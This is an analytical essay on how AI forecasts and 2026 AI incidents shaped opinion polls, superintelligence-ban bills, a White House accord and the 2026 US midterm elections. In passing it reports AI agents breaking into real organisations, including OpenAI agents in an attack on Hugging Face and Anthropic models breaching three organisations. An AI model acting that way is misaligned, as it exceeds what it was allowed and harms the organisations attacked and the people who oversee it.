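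This is the clearest British case of a message about the pace of AI progress reaching the person best placed to act on it. It also suggests that convincing a leader isn't enough to produce a law quickly. Burnham planned to seek an international agreement at a G20 summit in November 2027. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will be eight times as long by then. He may still introduce a bill at home, but Labour has not fulfilled its manifesto promise.

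### Briefings and documents in Washington

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published the month before. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on.

On that reasoning, faster progress is a reason to keep going, because it then matters more who builds very powerful AI first. The administration later rejected what it called overly burdensome regulation, and an executive order ruled out compulsory licences for new models. Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Vance told AI companies in September 2026, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". By then well over a year had passed and AI agents had attacked real companies, so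 we can't attribute the remark to the scenario.

ControlAI also briefs Congress. With the equivalent of little more than one full-time employee, it met 18 members and staff from more than 90 offices in about nine months. Miotti, who runs the organisation, writes that it shared a draft ban on superintelligence with offices of both parties. On 23 and 24 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills for such a ban.

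The bills followed the briefings, but they differ from the draft that Miotti describes, which weakens the case for crediting the briefings. His draft would prohibit superintelligence while letting other AI development continue. Casar's bill would also pause work on most models trained with at least 10^25 computational operations until a new federal department had safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Miotti's article also criticises proposals that would only slow AI down. The briefings may have made Congress more willing to consider a ban, but so may the summer of incidents that preceded the Sanders and Casar bills as well as Sobel's.

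Both bills went to committee, and neither has become law. Even a bill with majority support would face a president who opposes binding rules. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

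## Opinion and policy before and after the events of 2023 to 2026

Lawmakers in London and Washington proposed bans on superintelligence in September 2026, after hearing years of forecasts about AI and shortly after seeing AI agents break into real companies. Political scientists have long studied when such events lead to laws. Two of their theories lead to different predictions about AI, which can be roughly tested against repeated polls and policy decisions with known dates.

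### Two theories of how attention becomes policy

John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. He argued that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials notice problems, specialists draft proposals on many subjects, and election results and the public mood change for other reasons. A policy window opens when all three favour action at once. Windows close quickly, so advocates need a finished proposal before one opens.

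Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, rare and at least potentially harmful, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Such an event gives people who already wanted change new evidence and allies, while their opponents tend to reply that it was a freak accident or that existing rules are adequate. Congress had argued over an oil pollution law for more than a decade before the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, and it passed one within 17 months of the spill.

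A rising time horizon does not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because nothing sudden happens and nobody gets hurt. On his theory, a new forecast should attract much less political attention than an AI break-in. In Kingdon's theory, forecasts matter indirectly because they can persuade specialists to draft laws years before an event draws wider attention. If Kingdon is right, governments will act fastest where a draft is ready and the people in power want it.

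Birkland's theory is easier to test than Kingdon's, because researchers can count hearings and news stories before and after an event. Kingdon's is harder to refute, since anyone can explain a government's inaction by saying that the politics weren't right. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, fits Birkland's theory only partly. Policymakers and the public learned of it at the same time, but it was a popular product rather than a disaster.

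### Where American opinion stood in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The Sentience Institute, which surveys attitudes to AI, counts more than 33,700 signatories. In May the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that García Martínez later showed to British lawmakers.

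*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports that 51% of 2,444 US adults surveyed on 14 April supported such a pause and 25% opposed it. YouGov had recently found 58–61% support using other wordings. Elsey and Moss think the difference may be due to their more neutral question, which said only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and included an opposing view. But one of YouGov's versions also included an opposing view, and support was still 60%.

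Elsey and Moss also found that 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth University had put support at 55% in January with a very similar question. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good was 41% in Monmouth's poll and 31% in Elsey and Moss's. Neither difference is good evidence of a change in opinion, because the polls offered different answer options and Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". GPT-4 and the open letter came out between the two polls, but if they had increased support for regulation by alarming the public, the share expecting more harm than good would probably not have been lower in the later poll.

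In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, 49% of respondents said AI development was too fast, 30% said its pace was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow, and 19% were uncertain. When asked whether they supported regulation that slows AI development, 71% said yes, but 37% also said yes when asked whether they opposed it. Those figures add up to 108%, which suggests that some people agree with whatever a survey puts to them, so support may have been as low as 63%.

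Even that is a clear majority, but few people gave the subject much thought. In Elsey and Moss's poll, 72% said they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. When asked to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war. Most Americans therefore favoured regulation before any of the events of 2026, and at a time when most people didn't worry much about AI.

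### Questions that pollsters have repeated

The best comparison of opinion on pace before and after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face comes from YouGov, which seems to have asked the same question both times. At the end of May 2026, it found that 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. On 25–27 July, nine days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it found 63% (YouGov, 2026). If both polls had July's margin of error of 3.3 points, the true change lies between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3, so the news had not greatly increased the majority by then.

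Comparing polls that treat undecided respondents differently can create a false trend. YouGov (2026) reported that 71% of respondents on 9–11 May thought AI development was moving too fast, and the share in the poll three weeks later was six points lower. But the May answers add up to 100%, which leaves no room for "not sure", whereas about 12% of the later respondents chose none of the three answers. Among those who did choose one, 74% said "too quickly", three points more than in May.

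For the same reason, the 49% in the 2023 AIMS survey and the 63% that Pew Research Center found in February 2026 don't show a 14-point increase. The AP-NORC Center's 64% from September 2026 has no earlier reading for comparison.

More pollsters have repeated questions about worry, harm or regulation. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) covers every year since 2021, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) goes back to 2023. Fox News has compared voters' concern about AI with its own 2023 results, and did the same for other questions in *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) and *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about harm twice, eleven months apart. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of mostly the same people, which makes it the best evidence on opinion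 in the first half of 2026. Each row of the table is a separate series, so percentages are comparable only within a row.

| Pollster and answer | Readings |
|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Fox News: concerned about AI | 56% (2023), 63% (December 2025), 66% (2026) |
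| Fox News: AI will change the way we live "a lot" in the next few years | 43% (2023), 53% (March 2026) |
| Fox News: confident that the federal government can regulate AI properly | 39% (2023), 36% (January 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March 2026), 68% (June–July 2026) |
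| YouGov: AI is advancing too quickly | 65% (May–June 2026), 63% (July 2026) |

Some of these changes are too small to interpret. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes from the Fox News figures that Americans "increasingly believe" the government can't regulate AI properly. Confidence fell by three points, but the margin of error for comparing two polls of about 1,000 voters each is around four points.

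### One jump, then three flat years

The largest change in the table is the 14-point rise in concern that Pew recorded between 2022 and 2023. Pew took the 2022 reading in mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and found almost no change from the year before. Concern rose over the following months, when ChatGPT spread, OpenAI released GPT-4 and both open letters appeared. People may have reacted to using the product, to the warnings or to the news coverage of either, but two annual readings aren't enough to separate these effects.

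Concern then stayed between 50% and 52% for three years while METR's 50% time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to roughly 16 hours, so concern did not rise with AI's abilities. Perhaps most people who were going to worry had started by 2023, or perhaps people never judged AI by its abilities.

Concern was stable overall but changed considerably within age groups. Between 2023 and 2026 it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. An alarming event that everyone heard about would be unlikely to move the two groups in opposite directions. Worries about work are a more likely explanation for the rise among young adults, since the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years.

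Gallup's repeated questions come closest to measuring whether the public has noticed AI's progress. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who said AI performed worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Americans still rated AI below people on every task Gallup asked about in both years. METR measured the fastest progress on software tasks, not on these, and AI may have remained worse than people at some of them. But the changes are small given how much the best models improved, which supports the developers' claim that the public is slow to notice.

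Expectations have changed more than these ratings. The share of voters in Fox News polls who expected AI to change their lives "a lot" rose by ten points between 2023 and early March 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting harm rose by 11 points in under a year, though the share with no opinion fell by about seven. Personal experience probably doesn't explain these changes, because Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 21% said AI affected their day-to-day lives "a lot" in both years. The changes came before Mythos, so neither Mythos nor the July breach can have caused them.

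### Opinion after Mythos and the July breach

Amodei believes that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, changed policymakers' minds. The Annenberg surveys took place before and after the announcement, so they are a good test of whether it also changed the public's. Of the 1,330 people in the first survey, 93% also answered the second, so a change in who took part can't explain much of any difference between the results.

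Public opinion hardly changed between the two surveys. Among the people interviewed twice, the share who said government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 7.1. The share who expected AI to harm the country over the next decade fell slightly. In the first survey, 78% reported having heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 76% in the second. Mythos may have been big news in Washington and at software companies without making much impression elsewhere.

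The same people did change their minds about data centres. Opposition to new ones in their own area rose from 49% to 61%, and among Republicans from 39% to 54%. People can see a data centre, and they worry that it will raise their electricity bills. In a poll that RealClearPolling reported in February, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job loss. The Los Angeles Times notes that data centres had become an issue in several major election races, so local campaigns probably contributed too.

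Opposition to data centres fits Birkland's theory only in part. No single accident caused it, but the harm is concentrated in particular places, where residents can organise against a specific building. An increase in AI models' time horizons has no comparable local effect for people to organise against.

The July breach of Hugging Face is closer to Birkland's definition. It was sudden and harmful, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks afterwards. YouGov's July poll may have come too early to register a reaction. The fullest reports, which found that about 700 agents had taken part, appeared a month later. Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations also came too late for the poll.

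Incidents can also affect support for regulation in opposite ways. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in the 2023 AIMS data that people who saw AI as riskier or trusted the government more were more supportive of regulation. If an incident makes AI look dangerous and the government look helpless, the two effects could partly cancel out. However, these are correlations from a single survey conducted three years before the breach.

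Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) found in May that 77% of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Fox News gives no earlier reading, so the poll can't show whether Mythos changed voters' views. Despite their growing concern, voters under 30 were less likely than those over 65 to call regulation urgent (69% against 84%), so a youth revolt over AI seems less likely to produce laws.

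### What officials said they were responding to

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the clearest case of a US government acting on the pace of AI, came before any of the incidents. It cited the "rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing" and required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Biden issued the order less than a year after ChatGPT and the open letters. Trump revoked it 15 months later, on his first day back in office.

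California's governor, Gavin Newsom, cited the pace of AI as a reason for vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that a bill covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security about "this fast-moving technology". A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The law also requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to it every year.

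Kingdon's theory explains the difference between the two decisions fairly well. The governor was the same and no AI disaster had occurred in between, but the proposal was different. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended much of what SB 53 contains. Forecasts of rapid progress may have been one reason these experts took the subject seriously, and that indirect role would fit Kingdon's theory.

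In August 2025 Illinois barred AI systems from providing therapy, and officials presented the law as protecting patients from harmful advice by chatbots. This specific harm and its remedy are both easy to describe, so a legislator can support such a rule without any view on how capable AI will be in 2028.

The Trump administration has mostly cited competition. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that American companies had to be free to innovate to win a race with the country's adversaries. Any openness Mythos created did not extend to the binding rules Amodei wanted. His June 2026 essay mentions an executive order, but the administration has ruled out compulsory licences for new models.

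In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the July breach, according to Axios. This is better evidence of an event's influence than a change in the polls, because the investigation is explicitly about the breach. But starting an investigation is much easier than passing a law, since it doesn't need a majority or the president's signature.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier" and the accord

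In September the industry's leaders asked for a slowdown. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.) AI company employees made their own appeal in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed that developers admit outside evaluators, the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and governments cooperate internationally.

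Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. Birkland's theory predicts replies like Zuckerberg's, in which a company argues that existing arrangements work.

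Trump rejected the idea within two days. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. He later said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". His stated reason was that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times. He did not change his position, although 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

Sloan thought the issue had "absolutely no political red meat whatsoever" because questions of alignment and control are so abstract. The polls give a more specific reason why a politician might hesitate. Most voters want care, but they disagree about who should oversee AI. In the December Fox News poll that Balara reported, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Voters are also divided on international cooperation, which both Pachocki and Amodei want. In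 Fox News' May poll, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act alone. Six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone, so Trump had little reason to fear his own supporters on this point.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". On the same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

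The companies' offers seem to have influenced the accord. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outsiders examine their work, and the accord's external auditor is a similar but vaguer idea. On Kingdon's theory, the summer's incidents supplied the problem and the companies supplied a proposal, but the president's opposition to binding rules limited the result. With the midterms five weeks away, it may also have been useful to be seen acting. The accord could make a stronger law less likely. Kingdon observed that policy windows often close once politicians feel they have dealt with a problem.

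### What the timing can show

Dates are most useful for ruling out causes. SB 53 can't be a response to Mythos, which came out seven months later. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September, after a summer of AI break-ins, so many readers must have assumed that the break-ins prompted it.

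The remaining causes are much harder to separate by date. In the three weeks before the accord, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, Amodei published his essay, Trump and China's president Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, and OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after another incident. ControlAI was briefing Congress throughout. Amodei's essay was also not purely a forecast, since he wrote it after his own company's models had broken into real organisations. People who had ignored such warnings in 2023 may have listened in 2026 because of the break-ins, in which case both the warnings and the break-ins were necessary.

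Surveys that are under way when news breaks can better measure its effect, because researchers can compare people who answered just before it with people who answered just after. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 668 people between 7 and 19 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. But the interviews continued for only a few days after the disclosure and ended before OpenAI concluded, on 20 July, that its agents were probably responsible. The comparison would therefore miss reactions to most of what made the story alarming. A pollster that asked the same people about AI every week could measure how their opinions changed after the next incident.

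The evidence so far suggests that visible events have influenced officials more than forecasts have. Hawley's investigation cites the breach, and few official decisions since Biden's order have been based on how fast AI is improving. The evidence that events changed public opinion is weaker. ChatGPT's release and the warnings of 2023 came too close together to separate their effects, and up to late July the incidents of 2026 had no clear effect on answers to repeated survey questions about pace or regulation. Forecasts seem to have mattered most before the events, when they gave experts and advocates a reason to prepare laws that hardly anyone was yet asking for.

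## The 2026 US midterm elections as a test of a mandate

The midterms on 3 November 2026 were American voters' first chance since the summer's AI break-ins to reward or punish members of Congress over AI. Democrats won both chambers, and some immediately treated the result as a mandate to act against AI companies. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether elections can confer mandates at all.

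### Two ideas of a mandate

"Myth of the Presidential Mandate" (1990), by Robert Dahl, makes the classic case for doubting that an election gives the winner a mandate for specific policies. To claim a mandate for a policy, a winner would have to know that most voters wanted it and that it was a reason for their choice. The vote count shows neither, because a ballot records only which candidate a voter preferred. Dahl wrote about presidents, but his argument is at least as strong for Congress, whose members win hundreds of separate races on different promises.

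Suppose a candidate promises to cap electricity prices, ban new data centres and test AI models before release. Three groups, each making up 18% of voters, support her because each likes a different one of these promises, though it dislikes the other two. She wins with 54% of the vote. If her opponent's voters dislike all three promises, then 82% of voters oppose each one.

Dahl accepted that surveys can show why people voted as they did, which ballots do not. Exit polls record both how people voted and why, so they are the right evidence for testing a claim like Casar's or Anthropic's, provided they include questions about the policy.

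In *Mandate Politics* (2006), Lawrence Grossback, David Peterson and James Stimson study how members of Congress respond to elections. Members have to guess what a result meant, and they worry about guessing wrong. When a result is large and surprising and commentators agree on its meaning, some members vote differently than they have in the past. Grossback, Peterson and Stimson found this pattern after the elections of 1964, 1980 and 1994, and it faded within months. On this view, politicians can create a mandate by believing in one, even if they have misread the voters.

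The 1994 midterm is the closest parallel, because the opposition party won both chambers of Congress. Republicans then passed welfare reform, which President Clinton vetoed twice before signing a third version in 1996. The perceived mandate may have made him more willing to compromise, but he could still veto bills.

### What voters said about AI

Democrats gained seven Senate seats. That gave them 54 in the count that ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) showed the next morning, when Mississippi was still too close to call. One of the gains was in Kansas, where no Democrat had won a Senate race since 1932, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). Democrats also took more than two dozen House districts from Republicans.

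The most quoted evidence of AI's part in this is NBC's exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* gives the same total, 56%, but says the question was about "AI and data centers".

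The two descriptions would cover different groups of people. Someone who lives beside a noisy data centre could say yes to either, while someone who fears that AI will escape human control might say yes only to the broader one. The total also doesn't show whether people support or oppose data centres, since a builder who wants the construction work can call them crucial too.

Six news organisations, including NBC, CNN, CBS and ABC, used a single survey by the polling firm SSRS, according to the encyclopedia article *2026 United States elections*. The other networks' figures therefore can't independently confirm NBC's. The survey was very large, and NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) gives its margin of error as 0.6 points. But "exit poll" is a loose name for it. Verasight (2026), which runs a survey panel, supplied 52,414 of the interviews, so many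 respondents weren't interviewed outside a polling place. The margin of error doesn't cover any difference between people who join such panels and people who don't.

Respondents could also name any number of issues as major factors. CBS News (2026) reports that majorities of young voters, Latinos and women called the cost of living crucial, compared with the 23% of all voters who said so about data centres. When respondents had to choose one top issue, 39% picked the economy, 32% democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). Those shares total 100%, so AI was apparently not on the list. In a Wisconsin poll that did compare data centres with other concerns, they ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against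 AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

Voters were much clearer about Trump. The Pulse of NH's *ABC News Voter Polls explain how Democrats won the US House* reports that 43% said they were voting to oppose him and 16% to support him. Of those who said they were opposing him, 96% voted for Democrats. Democrats won about 54% of the House vote in the same survey, so roughly three-quarters of their votes came from this group.

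Those voters may also have disliked AI, but a dislike of data centres did not reliably decide how people voted. In NBC's poll, 76% opposed a new data centre in their community. Even if every Democratic voter was among them, 22% of all voters opposed a data centre and still didn't vote for a Democrat, which is nearly half of the people who voted for someone else. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a local data centre and voted Republican anyway.

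The best evidence that the issue changed some votes comes from an August survey of 1,000 adults. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that opponents of local data centres intended to vote Democratic by 48% to 25%. The link remained after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics, but it is still a correlation. A Republican who was already tired of Trump might have become more willing to criticise both him and the data centres he was promoting.

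### Five complaints with different remedies

In the exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. Voters can hold that opinion for very different reasons, and most of the concerns raised in the campaign need a remedy other than a law on frontier models.

| Complaint | Remedy that addresses it directly | Would testing frontier models help? |
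|---|---|---|
| A data centre nearby | Local ban, moratorium or zoning rule | No |
| Electricity prices | Make developers pay the full cost of their power | No |
| Job losses | Retraining, income support or limits on automation | Very little |
| Corporate power | Investigations, competition law, limits on political money | Somewhat, if outsiders can inspect the companies |
| Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Testing, incident reports, power to block a release | Yes |

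In the August survey, respondents explained their opposition to data centres in their own words. Environmental damage was the most common reason (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), broad distrust of AI and the industry (13%) and utility costs (10%). Only about one in eight raised AI itself. But people usually answer an open question with what comes to mind first, so some of the 90% who didn't mention utility costs may also have been unhappy with their bills.

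Candidates linked data centres to the cost of living. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after a campaign in which tax breaks for data centre developers were a major subject. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, wants a moratorium on new data centres, an end to the industry's tax breaks and a rule that developers pay for all their electricity. Neither campaign relied on voters having a view of how quickly AI was improving.

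The exit-poll reports contain little about jobs, though Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear "about being replaced by AI". Concern about corporate power is clearer in the results. About seven in ten House voters said the economic system favours the wealthy, and those voters backed Democrats by about three to one. Annie Andrews, who won a Senate seat in South Carolina, campaigned for phone-free schools and better protection of children online, which are rules for technology companies but not for frontier models.

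A few winners did talk about frontier risk. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that tech titans were building bunkers while warning that their own creations risked human extinction. Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat, as did Manny Rutinel, who made his work on AI law central to his campaign in Colorado. The Colorado law Rutinel is known for mainly addressed discrimination by automated systems, for example in hiring and lending, so a candidate who wins on "AI regulation" may not have won on catastrophic risk.

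### Forty-one local votes

Some voters also voted directly on data centres. A tally by Ballotpedia and CNBC found 41 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The industry lost on all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Other counts differ because trackers include different measures and some results came in late. Stateline reported 33 restrictions passed or leading on election night, with about a dozen uncounted, and NDTV Profit gives 43 cities.

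The measures varied. Some banned data centres, while others set energy limits, paused construction or only advised officials to act. One in Kansas prohibited a type of battery storage. The measures also came from places where someone had organised a campaign, so 40 wins out of 41 doesn't mean that 98% of American towns would vote the same way.

These results avoid one of Dahl's objections, because people who vote for a moratorium are voting on that policy, not on a party or a president. But supporting a moratorium doesn't necessarily mean supporting frontier AI regulation. A voter can support a ban in her county and be content for the company to build elsewhere, whereas a frontier law like the RAISE Act applies to the developer and its models wherever the computers are. A moratorium also treats data centers that train the most capable models much like those that store personal photos.

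Restrictions on construction could still slow frontier AI, since developers need computing power to train larger models. Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data centre capacity. But developers can build in other states, as some analysts expect, or give training priority over customers when capacity is short. Slower construction would also not improve the safety of the models they still train.

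CBS News found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose local data centres, while those who think it will help society are more open to them. Pollsters could find out how far opposition to data centres overlaps with support for frontier regulation by asking the same people about a local ban and compulsory safety tests, with the costs of each. Until they do, direct polling on AI rules is better evidence of support for frontier regulation than the ballot measures.

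### What the money bought

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, as long as they don't coordinate their spending with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules and has received at least $20 million from Anthropic, which exposes it to accusations of regulatory capture.

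| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races uncalled |
| Share elected | 59% | 85% |

These totals come to $117 million, but *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites an independent tracker that puts AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Public First's total is self-reported, and Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race, which a count of congressional seats would leave out.

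Leading the Future's higher win rate is almost no evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 97% chance of winning without its help, and the other eight each had a 30% chance, they would be expected to win about 41 seats (40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.3) even if the money had no effect. Measuring influence requires comparing the results with what would have happened without the spending. If Public First's 17 candidates would otherwise have won eight seats, its spending gained two, despite a much lower win rate.

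A seat that is safe in November may have been closely contested in the spring primary. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina narrowly won her Democratic primary with the help of more than $1.6 million from a Public First group. If the money decided that race, it did so eight months before the general election.

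The most expensive contest was June's Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat, in which Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. By Stan's figures, Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost. The win rates understate Leading the Future's success because they count only the candidates it supported, not those it helped to defeat. Other state legislators may now be more reluctant to sponsor AI laws.

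But Bores's defeat is poor evidence that voters rejected such laws, since the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The race also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, and the race brought more AI safety advocates into the campaign.

In the general election, Leading the Future's network spent heavily on only one competitive race, supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million and NDTV Profit at more than $4.1 million. Her opponent, Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, told Miller and colleagues that the result showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". He may be right, but Republicans also lost in Kansas and Iowa, and a swing of that size could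 have defeated Graham regardless of who paid for her advertisements.

Donors want access as well as wins. A donation in a safe seat can give Leading the Future access to a member who will probably serve for years, and the group needs only enough allies to block or weaken a bill. But access doesn't guarantee agreement. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Byron Donalds, whom it supported for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

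Advertising is another sign of what campaigns thought would persuade voters. According to the tracking firm AdImpact, campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million during the general election on advertisements about data centres, almost all of them negative. These advertisements were about data centres rather than model testing, and spending on them was nearly one and a half times the two AI networks' combined spending.

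### Who claims a mandate

Representative Greg Casar, who had introduced the House bill to ban superintelligence, called the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". He said the new majority must protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would need to plant new forests for the paper. Carson called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" and expects AI safety to be a test for candidates of both parties in 2028.

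Markey, Carson and Casar all had reason to read the result this way, but they don't seem to be claiming the same mandate. Investigations would satisfy Markey's and binding safety rules would satisfy Carson's, while Casar's statement covers almost every complaint about AI. A voter who wanted cheaper electricity may not have meant to support any of these mandates.

CBS News called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump", and PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by him. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, but the exit poll doesn't support this view. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) finds that the Democrats' voters were united against Trump but split over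 which issues mattered most. Franzen sees no single Democratic mandate on AI, because the party's winners came from such different states.

*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Huddleston and Gardner, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, distinguishes between AI's role in the campaign, its influence on voters' decisions, and its effect on policy debates. The distinction is useful because AI was clearly prominent in the campaign, but there is less evidence that it changed many votes, and it could affect policy without doing so.

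By Dahl's standard, the case for a mandate on frontier models is weak, because exit-poll reports cover voters' views on data centres and on AI's overall harm but not on any frontier law. The case for a mandate on data centres is much stronger, at least in the places that voted on them.

Casar has a stronger case under Grossback and his co-authors' standard. The result was large and surprising. Keeter (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, notes that polls generally understated the Democrats' advantage. Some politicians had also begun to change their positions before the vote. Governor Greg Abbott, who had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development", announced a halt to data centre permits during the year and still lost to Hinojosa. Republican strategists now say openly that the party's message about beating China failed. But agreement on what the result meant is missing.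 Commentators have attributed it to Trump, prices, corruption and data centres as well as to AI.

### After the vote

Democrats can investigate AI companies without Republican votes once they take over the committees in January. The Washington Post expects them to do this before they attempt major legislation. Investigations could matter for the argument about the pace of AI progress, because a committee can subpoena internal records that companies now summarise themselves, such as those behind Anthropic's automation index. Hawley, whose inquiry into OpenAI began under a Republican majority, will no longer control a committee's agenda.

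Passing a law is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so with 54 seats the Democrats would need six Republicans. They would need 13 to override a veto. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, made the point about the filibuster two days after the election. The results may have made bipartisan coalitions harder to build, since most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost.

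Trump has not softened since the election. He has threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, which would make it harder for them to avoid local bans that way. Sanders's and Casar's bills will expire with the current Congress in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

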